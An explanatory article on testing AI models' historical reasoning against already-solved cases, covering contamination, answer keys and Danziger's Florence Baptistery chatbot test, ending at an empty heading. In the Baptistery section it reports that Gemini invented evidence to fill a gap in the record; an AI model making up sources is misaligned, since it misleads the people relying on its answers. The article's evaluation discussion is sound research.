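# Testing AI historical reasoning on questions whose answers are already known

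## Why test a model on a historical question already answered

Researchers can test how well an AI model reasons about the past by giving it a problem that a historian has already solved. The model sees some or all of the evidence and proposes an answer, which an evaluator compares with the published one. Researchers have run tests of this kind since the late 1970s, at first on programs that looked for physical laws in tables of numbers and later on programs that looked for unnoticed links in medical papers. Today they mostly test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

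### Facts and interpretations

Much of what historians know is on record. If a charter gives the day on which a bishop consecrated a church, a historian who trusts the charter has the date. But the patron's reason for paying for the church may not be recorded anywhere, so a historian has to work it out from whatever evidence survives, such as a style of carving, a gap in the accounts or a quarrel mentioned in a letter. The result is a *historical interpretation*, an explanation of past events or objects (who, when, why) inferred from incomplete evidence.

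The line between recorded fact and interpretation isn't perfectly sharp, because some charters are forged and even accepting a date involves some judgement. But the difference matters for testing, because a model can remember or look up a recorded fact, but not an interpretation that no one has published. In *Cracking the mystery*, an essay about asking chatbots about the origins of the Florence baptistery, Danziger (2025) describes forming a new interpretation as stepping back from many pieces of medieval history and reconsidering "their importance and how they relate to one another". The pieces may all be in print already, but without the argument that joins them.

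### Why open questions are hard to score

If a model explains something historians have never settled, there is no known answer to check the explanation against, however well it reads. Researchers in literature-based discovery, which uses software to search published papers for connections nobody has noticed, have struggled with this problem for decades. *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* states that because the output is new, there is "no gold standard for comparison". Moreau (2023) argues in *Literature-based discovery* that the field has no solid foundation because it lacks a proper way to evaluate its results.

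Evaluators have alternatives to known answers. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, groups the usual ways of evaluating AI-generated research questions into expert ratings, ratings by another language model, and case studies, and objects that data could never show any of them to be wrong. Experts disagree, the wording of an answer can sway a model that acts as judge, and authors pick their own case studies. The problem is probably worse in history, because a chemist can often test a doubtful hypothesis with an experiment, while a historian may wait decades for the relevant letter to turn up.

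An evaluator can get around this difficulty by using a *solved case*, a historical question that already has an accepted or published answer. That answer serves as the *answer key* (or gold standard) against which the evaluator scores the model's answer. In a *rediscovery test*, the evaluator withholds a known finding and asks the model to reach it from what was available before the finding was made. An evaluator might instead give the model all the later scholarship and ask only which account the evidence favours.

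### Two forerunners

Starting in 1978, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues built a series of programs called BACON, which searched tables of measurements for laws. The known answers were the laws in physics and chemistry textbooks. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) lists the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law among the laws recovered. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) describes how BACON.4 found Kepler's law using six planets' distances from the Sun (D) and orbital periods (P). D and P rise together, so the program divided one by the other. The ratio D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplied those two and got D²/P. That quantity rises as D/P falls, so it multiplied again and got D³/P², which came out the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

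Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, had no known answer to work from in 1986 when studying Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers spasm in the cold. *EpiphaNet* recounts that a few papers reported unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells in Raynaud patients, while papers that never mentioned Raynaud's reported that dietary fish oil had the opposite effects. Swanson connected the two and suggested fish oil as a treatment. Swanson wrote in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) that nobody had proposed this before and that a clinical trial had since supported it. The finding then became a known answer that other people could use to test their programs. A program receives the literature from before the discovery and returns a ranked list of possible links, and it does well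 if fish oil is near the top. According to Moreau, this finding and a second of Swanson's, linking migraine with magnesium, have been the field's standard benchmark for three decades.

### The test in five steps

Whether the subject is BACON or a chatbot, the evaluator has the same five things to do, and each of them can go wrong.

1. Choose a case. The evaluator picks a question that has an answer, and preferably a number of questions that differ in period and in kind of evidence. The weak point is that people choose cases they happen to know or care about, and a handful of favourites may not represent the rest. Moreau notes that Swanson suffered from both Raynaud's and migraine. *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* adds a further worry, that designers will tune their systems to the few discoveries everyone uses.

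2. Fix the answer key. Before seeing any output, the evaluator writes down what counts as correct, and in how much detail. The weak point is that the published answer may be wrong, or cruder than the truth. Swanson's own case illustrates this: the 32-patient trial, published as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), found a benefit in primary Raynaud's, which arises on its own, and none in the secondary form that accompanies another disease. A key that reads "fish oil helps Raynaud's" would mark the more accurate answer as a deviation. And few historical answers have a randomised trial behind them.

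3. Decide what the model may see. This could be the bare question, a packet of sources or the whole literature up to some date. The weak point is that whoever selects the evidence may already have done the hard part of the discovery. BACON received distances and periods in neat columns. Kepler, as *Prediction and Inference* (2024) points out, had lists of planetary positions as seen from Earth, and had to guess that distance and period were the quantities to compare. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, is harsher. For the first version of BACON, the designers made up three planets whose numbers fitted Kepler's law exactly, as they acknowledged. For the law of refraction, the program's data did not match the tables that scholars had actually used since Ptolemy. Those tables fit a simple quadratic formula perfectly, so Heeffer concludes that a program working from the real historical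 data would have found a different law.

4. Score the answer. A numerical law either matches the key or it doesn't, but an essay on who built something and why can get the patron right and the motive wrong. The weak point is that careful readers disagree about what counts as a match. When Mao had two people judge independently whether later papers had answered a set of research questions, their agreement came to 0.17 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. One cheap precaution is a *null control*, an empty or deliberately wrong answer that the evaluator submits to see whether the scoring rejects it.

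5. Draw an inference. The evaluator wants to move from "it got this case right" to some statement about what the model can do. The weak point is that a single result can come about for reasons that have little to do with ability. A program might miss a known discovery just because it misread a term of several words, as *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* observes, and nobody knows how closely such failures track its usefulness in general. Success is no easier to read. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, grant that BACON reached the same laws as Ohm, Coulomb and Black while working in a way that differed from theirs in detail.

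Simon and colleagues saw a deeper problem with that last step. Until a program discovers something substantial and wholly new, they wrote, a critic can always say that its programmers supplied the necessary knowledge, perhaps without realising it. They knew of no formal procedure for settling this, so they could only inspect the program for hidden assumptions. They judged BACON reasonably free of them.

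### What a language model has already read

BACON.4 could be inspected that way because it ran on four general rules of thumb and contained no astronomy. A language model's training text almost certainly included Kepler's third law many times, and nobody can read through the model's contents to see what else is there.

The reason lies in how developers build these models. A language model is essentially a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In training, developers feed it text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, style and many facts, including the conclusions of historians whose work was in the text or was reviewed there.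 Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and graded answers to turn it into an assistant.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data includes no text. If a historian published a solution after that date, the model cannot have learned it in training. But outsiders often have to guess the date. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) compares machine-made hypotheses with later papers. For two of its models, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3, it used the month of release as the cutoff, and it cautions that its dates do not identify the models' true cutoffs.

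Web search removes even that protection. A model with search writes a query, other software runs it, and the text of the results goes into the prompt, the material the model works from when it answers. The model can then use an article published this morning, whatever the model's cutoff.

*Contamination*, which some researchers call data leakage, is the presence of the answer in a model's training data, its prompt or the sources it can search. An evaluator can control the prompt and the search results fairly well, but the training data is harder to control. *IdeaTaste* (2026), for example, tested whether models share researchers' sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Its agents could retrieve only literature published through 2025, and the answers came from papers published from January to August 2026. But four of the six models were also released in 2026 and might have seen some of those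 papers in training, so the test included two older models as a check.

Telling a model to forget what it knows does not reliably stop it from using later knowledge. *ExAnte* (2025) instructed models to answer as if from an earlier date. On some tasks this cut the share of answers that drew on later knowledge to single digits, but on a task about scientific publications no form of instruction got it below 38%. Contamination may not explain all of a model's success, though. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested models on forecasting whether cancer trials would be completed. The models recognised most of the trials and recalled many of the outcomes, but the best model still ranked trials clearly better than chance when the outcomes came after the models' training data.

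Two stronger remedies are to change the case or to change the model. A *blind condition* is a version of a test item with names and other identifying details replaced so that the model cannot recognise the case. The idea predates language models. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), researchers gave fourteen people Kepler's planetary data as columns of numbers, with no hint of what they measured. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close.

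The other remedy is an *old-text model*, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one. The proposed Einstein test, which would check whether such a model can arrive at general relativity, depends on the model having no later knowledge. Later knowledge is hard to keep out. Despite heavy filtering, some got into the 1913 model, partly through stray cataloguing data attached to the old texts.

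All of these are repairs to a *retrospective test*, a test on a question whose answer was already known. In a *prospective test*, the evaluator instead takes an open question and records the model's answer before the evidence needed to judge it exists or before anyone has read that evidence. For a historian, that might mean sealing the answer until an archive opens. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a review of how researchers test models that screen medical literature, notes that prospective studies avoid the leakage problem. Mao has set one up, with 200 research questions frozen on 17 August 2026 and due to be scored against the literature of 2027 to 2030. Swanson's fish oil proposal was in effect another, since it was published before the trial that tested it. That trial came only a couple of years later, but for a question about the eleventh century, new evidence may never appear.

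## The Florence Baptistery test of 2025

In December 2025 the art historian Elon Danziger described a retrospective test of this kind in the *New York Times*. He had spent several years working out who built the Baptistery of San Giovanni, the eight-sided church that faces Florence Cathedral. He then put parts of the problem to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and none of them reached his answer. The essay gives few details about the test, but Danziger had already explained the historical problem at length in a journal article.

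### Two dates from one book

Florentines in the later Middle Ages believed that their baptistery had once been a Roman temple of Mars. Nearly all scholars now place it in the eleventh or twelfth century, but no early document about its construction survives. Scholars worked instead from two dates. Pope Nicholas II supposedly consecrated the building in 1059, and its baptismal font supposedly arrived in 1128 from Santa Reparata, the old cathedral next door. Some scholars accounted for both dates by assuming that construction took several generations. Others, led by Guido Tigler of the University of Florence, relied only on the 1128 date and concluded that construction began in the 1110s.

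Danziger (2023), in *Fiorenza figlia di Roma* ("Florence, daughter of Rome"), traced both dates to a single book, Ferdinando Leopoldo Del Migliore's 1684 history of Florence. (The journal issue is dated 2023 but came out in April 2024.) Del Migliore was not a reliable source. In 1920 another scholar showed that he had made up a Florentine inventor of eyeglasses and the man's epitaph.

Del Migliore wrote that a senator, Carlo Strozzi, had found a record of the consecration among the papers of the convent of Santa Felicita. Danziger found what was probably this record, four pages of notes about the convent, in one of Del Migliore's notebooks. According to one sentence, Pope Nicholas consecrated the convent's church the day after he consecrated San Giovanni. The sentence has a blank where the number of years should be. The handwriting matches neither Del Migliore's nor Strozzi's. The writer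 refers to "our" convent and describes events of the 1630s, so Danziger concludes that she was a nun writing almost six centuries after the supposed consecration.

She may simply have been confused. A surviving papal bull proves that Nicholas consecrated Santa Felicita on 7 November 1059, and the baptistery celebrated its dedication every year on 6 November. Danziger suggests that someone turned "the day after San Giovanni's feast" into "the day after he consecrated San Giovanni", though he accepts that nobody can know. The stronger argument is that Strozzi wrote more than seventy pages on the two churches and never connected Nicholas with the baptistery. Nobody else has found an earlier source, although plenty of records survive of eleventh-century popes consecrating much less important churches.

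The evidence for the date of 1128 is even weaker. To find out when Santa Reparata had become the cathedral, Del Migliore looked for the earliest document that refers to its canons. He chose a lease of 4 July 1128, overlooking eight earlier documents, and assumed that the font must have moved when the cathedral did. The lease does not mention a font. Strozzi had reasoned in the same way from other evidence, and put the move around 1085 in one draft and around 1050 in others.

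### The case for Gregory VII

Without those two dates, Danziger had to date the building from other evidence, including its stonework. In the 1930s the architectural historian Walter Horn studied how Florentine masons of the period cut and laid their blocks. He found that the baptistery's stonework most resembled that of two churches: Santi Apostoli, first documented in 1075, and the later parts of San Pier Scheraggio, which probably also belong to the 1070s. Below its top storey, the baptistery lacks the regular alternation of thick and thin courses that masons used at San Miniato al Monte towards the end of the century.

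Charcoal from two lime pits between the baptistery and the cathedral gave a radiocarbon range of 1044 to 1102, centred on the early 1070s. That fits, but the range is wide, and archaeologists had previously connected the pits with work on the cathedral. Danziger set aside a mortar sample from the baptistery itself, which pointed to 1050 to 1080, because most of the mortar analysis had failed.

The baptistery is linked to a pope mainly through the Pantheon, the domed temple in Rome that became a church in the seventh century. The baptistery's shallow interior alcoves closely follow the Pantheon's, and its exterior window frames rework the small columned shrines along the Pantheon's inner wall. In the eleventh century the Pantheon had no priests of its own, and popes celebrated Mass there on a few major feasts. Danziger presumes that papal officials looked after it and suspects that they may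 have kept it closed between feasts. If so, a pope's circle was much more likely than a Florentine builder to think of it as a model. He adds that a local taste for antiquity should have produced more than the three classical-looking churches that Florentines got at about the same time. San Miniato, one of the three, also has a ground plan much like that of Santa Maria in Portico, a church in Rome that Pope Gregory VII consecrated in 1073.

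Conflict over the bishop of Florence may also have provided a motive for building the baptistery. Many church reformers detested Pietro Mezzabarba, who was bishop in the 1060s. Baptism was normally a communal ceremony on Holy Saturday, with oil that the bishop had blessed, but the reformer Pier Damiani wrote in a letter that three parishes were baptising without the oil because people despised Mezzabarba so deeply. Mezzabarba lost his post at a synod in Rome in 1068, after his monastic opponents had humiliated him with a trial by fire. Danziger argues that a large new baptistery would have been a fitting way to restore order. Beatrice and her daughter Matilda, the rulers of Tuscany, had the money for it, and Matilda was Gregory's closest ally.

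The step from "a pope" to "Gregory VII" is the weakest part of the argument. Gregory's predecessor, Alexander II, shared the interest in antiquity and had appointed Florence's new bishop by 1072. Danziger prefers Gregory because Alexander was devoted to Lucca, where he had been bishop, while Gregory had spent time in Florence and came to depend on it in his struggle with the emperor. No document names either man as the builder. Danziger acknowledges that the art historian Walter Paatz had already suspected Gregory's involvement in 1940. Danziger used this inference as the answer key for marking the chatbots, and whether it is firm enough for that purpose is a separate question.

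### What the chatbots did

Danziger calls the test a personal experiment. He took the chatbots "through different aspects of my investigation" rather than giving them the whole problem at once, and he reports on three of those aspects.

Danziger asked the AI models what they would read to solve the mystery. None of them suggested Tigler's *Toscana romanica* (2006), which argues for the later date. Danziger eventually rejected that date, but he says that reading Tigler made him take more seriously the possibility that everyone had the chronology wrong. Expecting a reading list to include a book for a conclusion he thinks is mistaken is demanding, but it was still a real omission. Tigler has also proposed that the 1059 consecration was really that of Santa Reparata, so anyone following up his work would have learned that one of the two dates might not belong to the Baptistery.

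Danziger next "nudged" the chatbots towards discovering that there is no known record of Nicholas consecrating the baptistery. ChatGPT and Claude found this out but didn't remark that it was suspicious. Gemini made up evidence that would have filled the gap.

None of the three chatbots reached Danziger's conclusion. He says they could extract relevant information from dense texts but couldn't put together "a wholly new idea". He doesn't say what they proposed instead, so we can't tell how close they came. A chatbot that answered "Alexander II and Beatrice, about 1072" would have come very close, while one that answered "a Florentine bishop, before 1059" would have made no progress. Danziger took the result to confirm that drawing new connections is far beyond current AI.

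The essay leaves out details needed to repeat the test. Danziger gives only the three brand names, each of which covers several models, some much more capable than others. He doesn't give his prompts or say how many times he ran them, which matters because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question well once and poorly the next time. He also doesn't say whether web search was on, whether he uploaded any sources, or whether each chatbot worked through the whole problem in one conversation or several.

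A newspaper essay has no room for a methods section, but basics such as the model and date take only a line or two. *The Bot and the Psalter* (Davis, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT could interpret page images of a multilingual psalter of 1516, and its abstract gives both the model (o4-mini-high) and the month. Another scholar went further and posted the full text of conversations with ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an archive titled *LLMs on their sentences*. The conversations took place on 2 January 2026, eleven days after Danziger's essay appeared.

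### An answer already in print

The missing detail about web search is the most serious one, because the answer was public well before the essay. The article came out in April 2024, and the Art Newspaper covered it that July. *New date proposed for when Florence's Baptistery of St John was built* (Imam, 2024) reported the 1070s date and an architect from the pope's entourage, but did not name Gregory. In September 2025 Danziger gave a lecture that anyone could watch online. The first sentence of the announcement, the British Institute of Florence's *The Mystery at the Heart of Florence*, gives the whole answer, including Gregory VII and Beatrice as the people behind the building.

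The full article is also free to read on a Heidelberg University website, where Danziger's abstract gives the 1070s date, the connection with the Pantheon and the involvement of Roman church reformers. Wikipedia's article, *Florence Baptistery*, also includes the theory, and an undated copy of it on another site lists Matilda of Tuscany in the summary box with the note "hypothesized". It isn't clear when either of these went up. Even without them, a chatbot with web search in the autumn of 2025 might have found the solution by searching for the obvious question. A chatbot without search might have been trained on some of this material, depending on its knowledge cutoff.

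It is rather odd, then, that all three chatbots failed. Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is, but here it seems not to have helped at all. Search may have been off, or Danziger's questions may have been so narrow that no chatbot searched for recent work on the building as a whole. Or perhaps one found the new theory but gave it little weight because so many pages had the old dates. Nothing in the essay settles this. If one of the chatbots had named Gregory VII, nobody could have told whether it had worked out the answer or read it.

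But some of the proof was in places a chatbot could not have looked. The nun's notes are in the national library in Florence, and Strozzi's drafts are in the state archive. Danziger transcribed the notes and parts of the drafts in an appendix to his article, but there is no sign that he showed the manuscripts to the chatbots. Without the article or the originals, a chatbot could not have compared the handwriting or noticed that Strozzi never mentioned the consecration.

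It could have begun to doubt the 1059 date from printed books, without entering an archive. Del Migliore supports his story by citing Ughelli's *Italia sacra*, a seventeenth-century reference work on Italian bishops. But as Horn pointed out in 1938, Ughelli describes the consecration of Santa Felicita at length and has nothing on San Giovanni. Giuseppe Richa's exhaustive 1757 history of the baptistery mentions neither the consecration nor the moving of the font. Finding this evidence would have required careful reading in Latin, German and Italian.

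### Why they may have failed

Danziger's explanation is that language models pick up patterns, so peculiar details and unorthodox opinions get lost. He gives the missing Tigler book as an example. This is probably at least partly right. A model learns from whatever text is common, and the common account of the baptistery is the old one. *Florence Bapistery & Florence Cathedral* (Ferzoco, 2020), a photo caption on a popular history website, states as fact that it was "built between 1059 and 1128". The evidence Gemini made up also supported the accepted date.

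But *Toscana romanica* is an Italian book on regional architecture, and the models may have had very little information about it. An easy check would be to ask the same model, with web search off, when Tigler thinks construction started. If it answers correctly, it had information about Tigler's argument and left the book off the list anyway, as Danziger suspects. If it can't answer, the omission is evidence of a gap in its training rather than a preference for the majority view.

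The best evidence for weak reasoning is the second stage, where ChatGPT and Claude had an important fact available but drew no conclusion from it. This evidence is limited, though, because most eleventh-century records are missing, so a missing one isn't suspicious in itself. Danziger became suspicious because so many comparable records survive, and because the man who had supposedly found this one never used it. Without those two facts, a chatbot had no particular reason to flag the gap. Gemini's invention of a source is harder to excuse, even if sources were scarce and a leading question may have encouraged it.

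Prompting may account for more of the failure than Danziger allows. If he asked about the consecration and the Pantheon in separate conversations, no chatbot had all the evidence at once, so it could hardly have made the connection. Wording matters too. "What would you read to solve this?" encourages a chatbot to list standard works, while "Which scholars reject the usual dating, and why?" encourages it to mention Tigler. A historian could ask the second question without already knowing the answer.

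A fairly simple experiment would separate these explanations for the final step, from clues to conclusion. The evaluator would take a model whose knowledge cutoff falls before April 2024, turn off search, and give it the evidence in one packet. The packet would include transcriptions of the nun's notes and Strozzi's drafts, Horn's findings on the stonework, the facts about papal Masses in the Pantheon, and the letter about Mezzabarba, but not Danziger's article or anything that draws on it. The evaluator would then ask who built the baptistery, when, and why.

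If the model now names Gregory or his circle, the original failure probably came from missing sources, or from clues that never appeared together in one conversation. If it still fails, the evaluator can try a blind condition in which the city, the popes and the churches are renamed, though the Pantheon might be hard to disguise. Success only under the false names would suggest that the familiar story was misleading the model, and failure under both would suggest weak reasoning. Each version would need several runs and more than one wording, since an answer that changes with the phrasing suggests that the prompt is affecting the result. Preparing the packet would also complete some of the historian's work in advance, as arranging the distances and periods in neat columns did for BACON.

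The essay contains nothing close to this, so the evidence for the explanations is uneven. Majority preference and weak judgement both fit what happened with the 1059 date. Missing sources and piecemeal questioning could explain the failure to reach Gregory VII at least as plausibly as a lack of reasoning ability, and Danziger reports nothing that would rule them out.

### Replies and reruns

Few of the people who responded to the essay in public asked about any of this. Newser's *Why AI Couldn't Crack an 11th-Century Italian Mystery* (2025) summarised it under the claim that chatbots can't match human historical insight, a broad conclusion to draw from one building and one questioner. In a blog post, *A historical problem solved by a human but that is beyond chatbots* (2025), the blogger agreed with Danziger and compared the result with their own work interpreting *Jaws* and *Heart of Darkness*.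 On a political discussion forum, the user marble falls posted excerpts in *I Asked ChatGPT to Solve an 800-Year-Old Italian Mystery* (2025) and drew five replies. One called chatbots plagiarism machines, and another said AI was still in its early stages. Nobody in the thread reported trying the questions again.

No one seems to have published a rerun with the models of 2026, so Danziger's result describes chatbots that are at least a year old. Newer ones might well do better, but repeating his questions would no longer show much. The *New York Times* essay, its reprints and its summaries all state the answer plainly, so a model that names Gregory VII today may just be repeating Danziger.

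## How certain the known answer is

Danziger judged the chatbots against a theory, so his verdict is only as reliable as that theory. Known answers vary widely in certainty. The most certain are those a reader can check with a calculation using the source itself. Next are answers that independent evidence has confirmed since they were proposed, then answers that most experts accept, and finally answers that rest on one scholar's published argument. This ranking is rough, because one person's careful argument can be better founded than a consensus nobody has examined for fifty years.

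### A sum in a merchant's book

In 1758 a clerk in Albany, New York, entered a sale in the daybook of the firm Shipboy & Henry: "To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1". Merchants then sold sugar in hard cones called loaves. The line ends with a price of 1 shilling and 4 pence per unit and a total of 0 pounds, 19 shillings and 1 penny. The puzzle is to work out what the 145 means.

The historian Mark Humphries works out the loaf's weight in *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?*, an October 2025 post in his newsletter, Generative History. With 12 pence to the shilling, the price is 16 pence a pound and the total is 229 pence. Dividing 229 by 16 gives 14 5/16, and a pound has 16 ounces, so the loaf weighed 14 lb 5 oz. A loaf of 145 lb would have cost £9 13s 4d, about ten times the written total.

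Anyone who can read the line can check Humphries's answer by redoing the sum. If a model's answer is 145 lb, it is almost certainly wrong, and the evaluator only has to find out whether the error came from transcribing the page or interpreting it. A small doubt remains because the clerk could have made a mistake.

Humphries came across the puzzle because a model had solved it. Google's test site occasionally offered users two answers to choose from, one apparently from an unreleased model that turned out to be Gemini 3.0. Humphries had told it to transcribe the page exactly as written, and it wrote "14 lb 5 oz". He thought the model had made this up until he did the arithmetic. The usual way of scoring transcriptions compares characters, so the answer still counted as an error, because the letters "lb" and "oz" aren't on the page. The same answer is therefore wrong if the key records what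 the clerk wrote and right if it records what the clerk meant.

At first this was a single result, because Humphries refreshed the site hundreds of times and never got the test model on that page again. He later received early access to Gemini 3.0 and reported a proper retest on its launch day, in Generative History's *The Sugar Loaf Test*. With the original prompt, the model now usually wrote "14 5", as instructed, and mentioned pounds and ounces only in its reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its answer. With a new prompt, which asked it to clarify the units and convert the prices, it gave the correct weight 20 times out of 20.

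Humphries thinks Gemini shows something like "emergent neuro-symbolic reasoning". He means that it has learned to manipulate symbols by rules, as people do in algebra, although as far as he knows its designers built nothing specifically for that. The daybook is unlikely to have been in Gemini's training data, since he photographed it himself in an archive that had miscatalogued it. But Gemini had surely been trained on other ledgers, so his colleague Lianne Leddy wrote out a new one in an invented currency with four units. The models had to work out the figure missing from each of its six entries and how many of each unit made up the next. Over 25 runs each, Gemini did far better than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

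There are several objections, some of them Humphries's own. A reader of the first post thought the gap between the 4 and the 5 looked slightly wider than the gap between the 1 and the 4. If so, a model with sharp enough vision could have read "14 5" off the page and had little left to deduce. Humphries writes "14 5" in the second post and calls the space ambiguous. A tiny mark above the 1 may stand for pounds. Even without the mark, a model that has seen many ledgers might expect a weight after a sugar loaf. A reasoning trace also doesn't necessarily describe what the model computed.

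The comparison with other models is also less clear than it looks. GPT-5.1 typically read the line as 15¼ lb at 1s 3d, and its answers included an explanation that the weight was inferred from the price and the total. Humphries counts this as bad logic because the figures don't quite multiply out. But 15¼ times 15 pence is 228¾ pence, a farthing short of the total, and the clerk seems to have rounded elsewhere on the page, charging 41 pence where the exact price was 40½. GPT-5.1 may well have worked backwards in the same way that impressed Humphries in Gemini, but from a misread price. This also means that the arithmetic reliably confirms the weight only if the price is legible. In the invented ledger, though, GPT-5.1 had trouble even when Humphries gave it the text instead of the image. It found five of the six missing figures but kept answering "1 loaf" or "10.5 loaves" where the sugar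 weighed 10.5 lb.

The weight of the loaf is about as certain as a historical answer can be, but how Gemini reached it is still unclear. Humphries grants that "we simply can't know" what happens inside the model. Arithmetic can't settle most questions that interest historians, such as why a pope might pay for a baptistery.

### Pots with handles

Linear B is a script that palace scribes in Crete and mainland Greece used on clay tablets in the Bronze Age. Michael Ventris, an English architect, grouped its signs by how they replaced one another in similar words, then gave most of them a sound, usually a consonant plus a vowel. In 1952 he concluded that the language was an early form of Greek.

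An obvious worry was that the argument was circular, because Ventris had picked sounds that made sense of the tablets he had. Arthur Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh, asked how anyone could know that the words offered as proof weren't the ones Ventris had started from. In *The Decipherment of Linear B*, Ventris's collaborator Chadwick (1958) calls this a fair objection at first sight and answers it with a toy cipher. Suppose a coded English text contains the nouns XYZ and ZYX, the verbs XY and ZY, and the adjectives XYYZ and YZZ. If XYZ is GOD, the rest come out as DOG, GO, DO, GOOD and ODD, all real words of the right part of speech. A wrong guess would turn the others into nonsense. The same principle applies to Linear B, but it is much harder to demonstrate with more than eighty signs.

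A tablet that had played no part in the decipherment convinced most scholars that it was correct. The archaeologist Carl Blegen had dug up the tablet at Pylos, in south-western Greece, in 1952, but nobody could study it until it had been cleaned the following spring. Blegen then read it using the sounds Ventris had given the signs. The tablet lists vessels, with a small picture beside each entry, and the words matched the pictures.

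| Picture | Signs, read with Ventris's sounds | Meaning in Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Three-legged cauldron, with the number 2 | ti-ri-po-de | two tripods |
| Pot with four handles | qe-to-ro-we | four-eared |
| Pot with three handles | ti-ri-jo-we | three-eared |
| Pot with no handles | a-no-we | without ears |

In May 1953 Blegen wrote to Ventris that the match between his Linear B readings and the drawings on the tablet seemed too good to be true, and asked, "Is coincidence excluded?" The drawings were an independent check because anyone can count a pot's handles, which the Greeks normally called "ears", without knowing the script.

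Beattie later alleged that Ventris had seen the tablet before finishing the decipherment, which in an AI test would be an accusation of contamination. Blegen pointed out that the tablet had been locked away until after Ventris announced the result, and was illegible until 1953. *The Acceptance of the Greek Solution for Linear B* (Tracy, 2018) gives Blegen and the Harvard scholar Sterling Dow much of the credit for the decipherment's acceptance in North America. *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B* (Thompson, 2019) reports that Beattie never accepted it, so even a very good answer key may not have unanimous support.

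More evidence came in 1955, when Chadwick found a fragment in a Cretan museum that showed half a horse's head and fitted a broken tablet already on display. The fragment supplied the missing first words of two lines about horse-like animals. The words read i-qo ("horses") and o-no ("asses").

A model that proposed some other language for Linear B would have to explain all these matches, so here too a mismatch almost certainly means the model is wrong. But this applies only to what the tablets confirmed. The Pylos tablet also lists three jars called qe-to, for which there was no obvious Greek word, and Chadwick admits that the descriptions of the tripods allow too many translations. If a model disagrees with the standard reading of those phrases, the pots with handles don't prove it wrong. An evaluator's answer key should cover only the language and the securely read words.

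### What most experts think

Three years before Blegen's letter, an answer key based on expert opinion would have marked the correct answer, Greek, as wrong. At the start of 1950, Ventris sent a questionnaire about the script to a dozen leading scholars, and ten replied. They disagreed about much, but no one seriously considered Greek, which Chadwick finds astonishing in retrospect. Most expected a relative of Greek, perhaps closer to Hittite, an ancient language of what is now Turkey. A minority expected something like Etruscan, including Ventris, who held that view until the middle of 1952.

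Sometimes historians have no consensus answer. In *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues point out that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to over 150 million. If an evaluator uses 100 million, roughly the midpoint, as the correct answer, a model that answers 60 million is scored as 40% too low, even though it may agree with a specialist's estimate.

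A wrong answer that scholars consider settled does more damage than an open dispute like this one, because few people think to check it. For much of the twentieth century, many scholars held that no Athenian public document with a three-stroke sigma could be later than 446/5 BC, when they thought a four-stroke form replaced it. They therefore dated a group of decrees about the Athenian empire to the 440s or earlier. A few historians objected that these dates didn't fit contemporary literary accounts. In 1990 photo-enhancement and laser scanning supported moving one inscription with the old letter from 458 to 418 BC, and scholars have since moved many of the others to the 420s.

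Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, used these decrees to test Ithaca, a model that estimates the date of a Greek inscription from its wording. Their dataset still had the old dates. They removed the disputed decrees, trained the model on the rest, and then used it to date the removed decrees. Its predictions averaged 421 BC and were on average 5 years from the newer dates, compared with 27 years for the dataset's labels.

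The decree of Kleinias, which regulates the collection of tribute, shows how the choice of date changes a model's score. The dataset uses the old date of 448/7 BC, while the newer date is 425/4. Ithaca predicted 424, which is more than twenty years off the dataset's label but right under the newer date. A model that simply repeated the label would get a perfect score on the dataset, but it would be more than twenty years off if the newer date is correct.

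The newer dates are still partly disputed, and Ithaca's similar estimates don't prove them. Ithaca was trained on dates that scholars had assigned to other inscriptions, so its estimates aren't independent evidence in the way the Pylos tablet was. But it worked from transcribed text, which doesn't show the shapes of the letters, so it couldn't apply the rule that had misled people.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale without anyone noticing. If a 100-question test has ten wrong answers in its key, a model that gets everything right scores 90, while one that has memorised the textbooks those answers came from scores 100. Experts had reviewed 14,000 of the 36,000 entries in the database behind Hauser and colleagues' test. The team expects fewer than 5% to change on review, but that could still mean up to 1,100 revisions among the 22,000 unreviewed entries.

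When a model disagrees with a consensus, the evaluator should find out what the consensus is based on before marking the answer wrong. A date is better supported if twenty experts reached it from different evidence than if all twenty relied on one rule about sigmas, which amounts to a single argument. Similarly, the two old dates for the Florence baptistery turned out to come from one book.

### One scholar's argument

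Danziger's solution has had little time to become a consensus. Wikipedia calls it a hypothesis and names Alexander II as a possible alternative to Gregory VII. If a model dates the building to the 1110s, its answer agrees with Guido Tigler's dating, not Danziger's. That could be a mistake, but Danziger's answer is uncertain, so matching or not matching it is only weak evidence of whether the model is right.

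The case is still usable if the evaluator scores each claim separately. The claim that no known early source records a consecration in 1059 is fairly certain, because other scholars can check it and would need only one document to refute it. A date in the 1070s is less certain, a pope's involvement less certain still, and the choice of Gregory over Alexander the least certain. If the only mark were for "Gregory VII", a model could fail despite getting everything right that Danziger has good evidence for.

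### Marking against a disputed key

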